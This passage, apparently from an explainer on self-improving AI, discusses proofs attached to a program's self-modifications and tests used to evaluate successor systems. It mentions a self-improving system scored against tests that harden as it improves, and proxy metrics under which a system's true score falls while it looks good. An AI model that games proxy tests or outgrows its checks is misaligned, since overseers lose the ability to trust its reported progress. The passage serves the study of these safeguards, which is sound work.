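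Programmers can also restrict how a system changes. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that every modification a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that programmers can prove properties of the system even as it changes. If the proof checker stays fixed, it can check each modification separately, so the system does not need a general proof that its successor reasons correctly. But the proofs protect only the properties that someone has specified.

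Tests can provide evidence about a successor when proofs are unavailable. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a self-improving system whose tests become harder as its agent improves. Its developers acknowledge that this is worrying, because "improvement" is meaningful only if the target stays fixed for long enough. A fixed test can also mislead if it measures only a proxy for what the designer wants. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that the system's true score can then fall, even if the system never changes its own goals.
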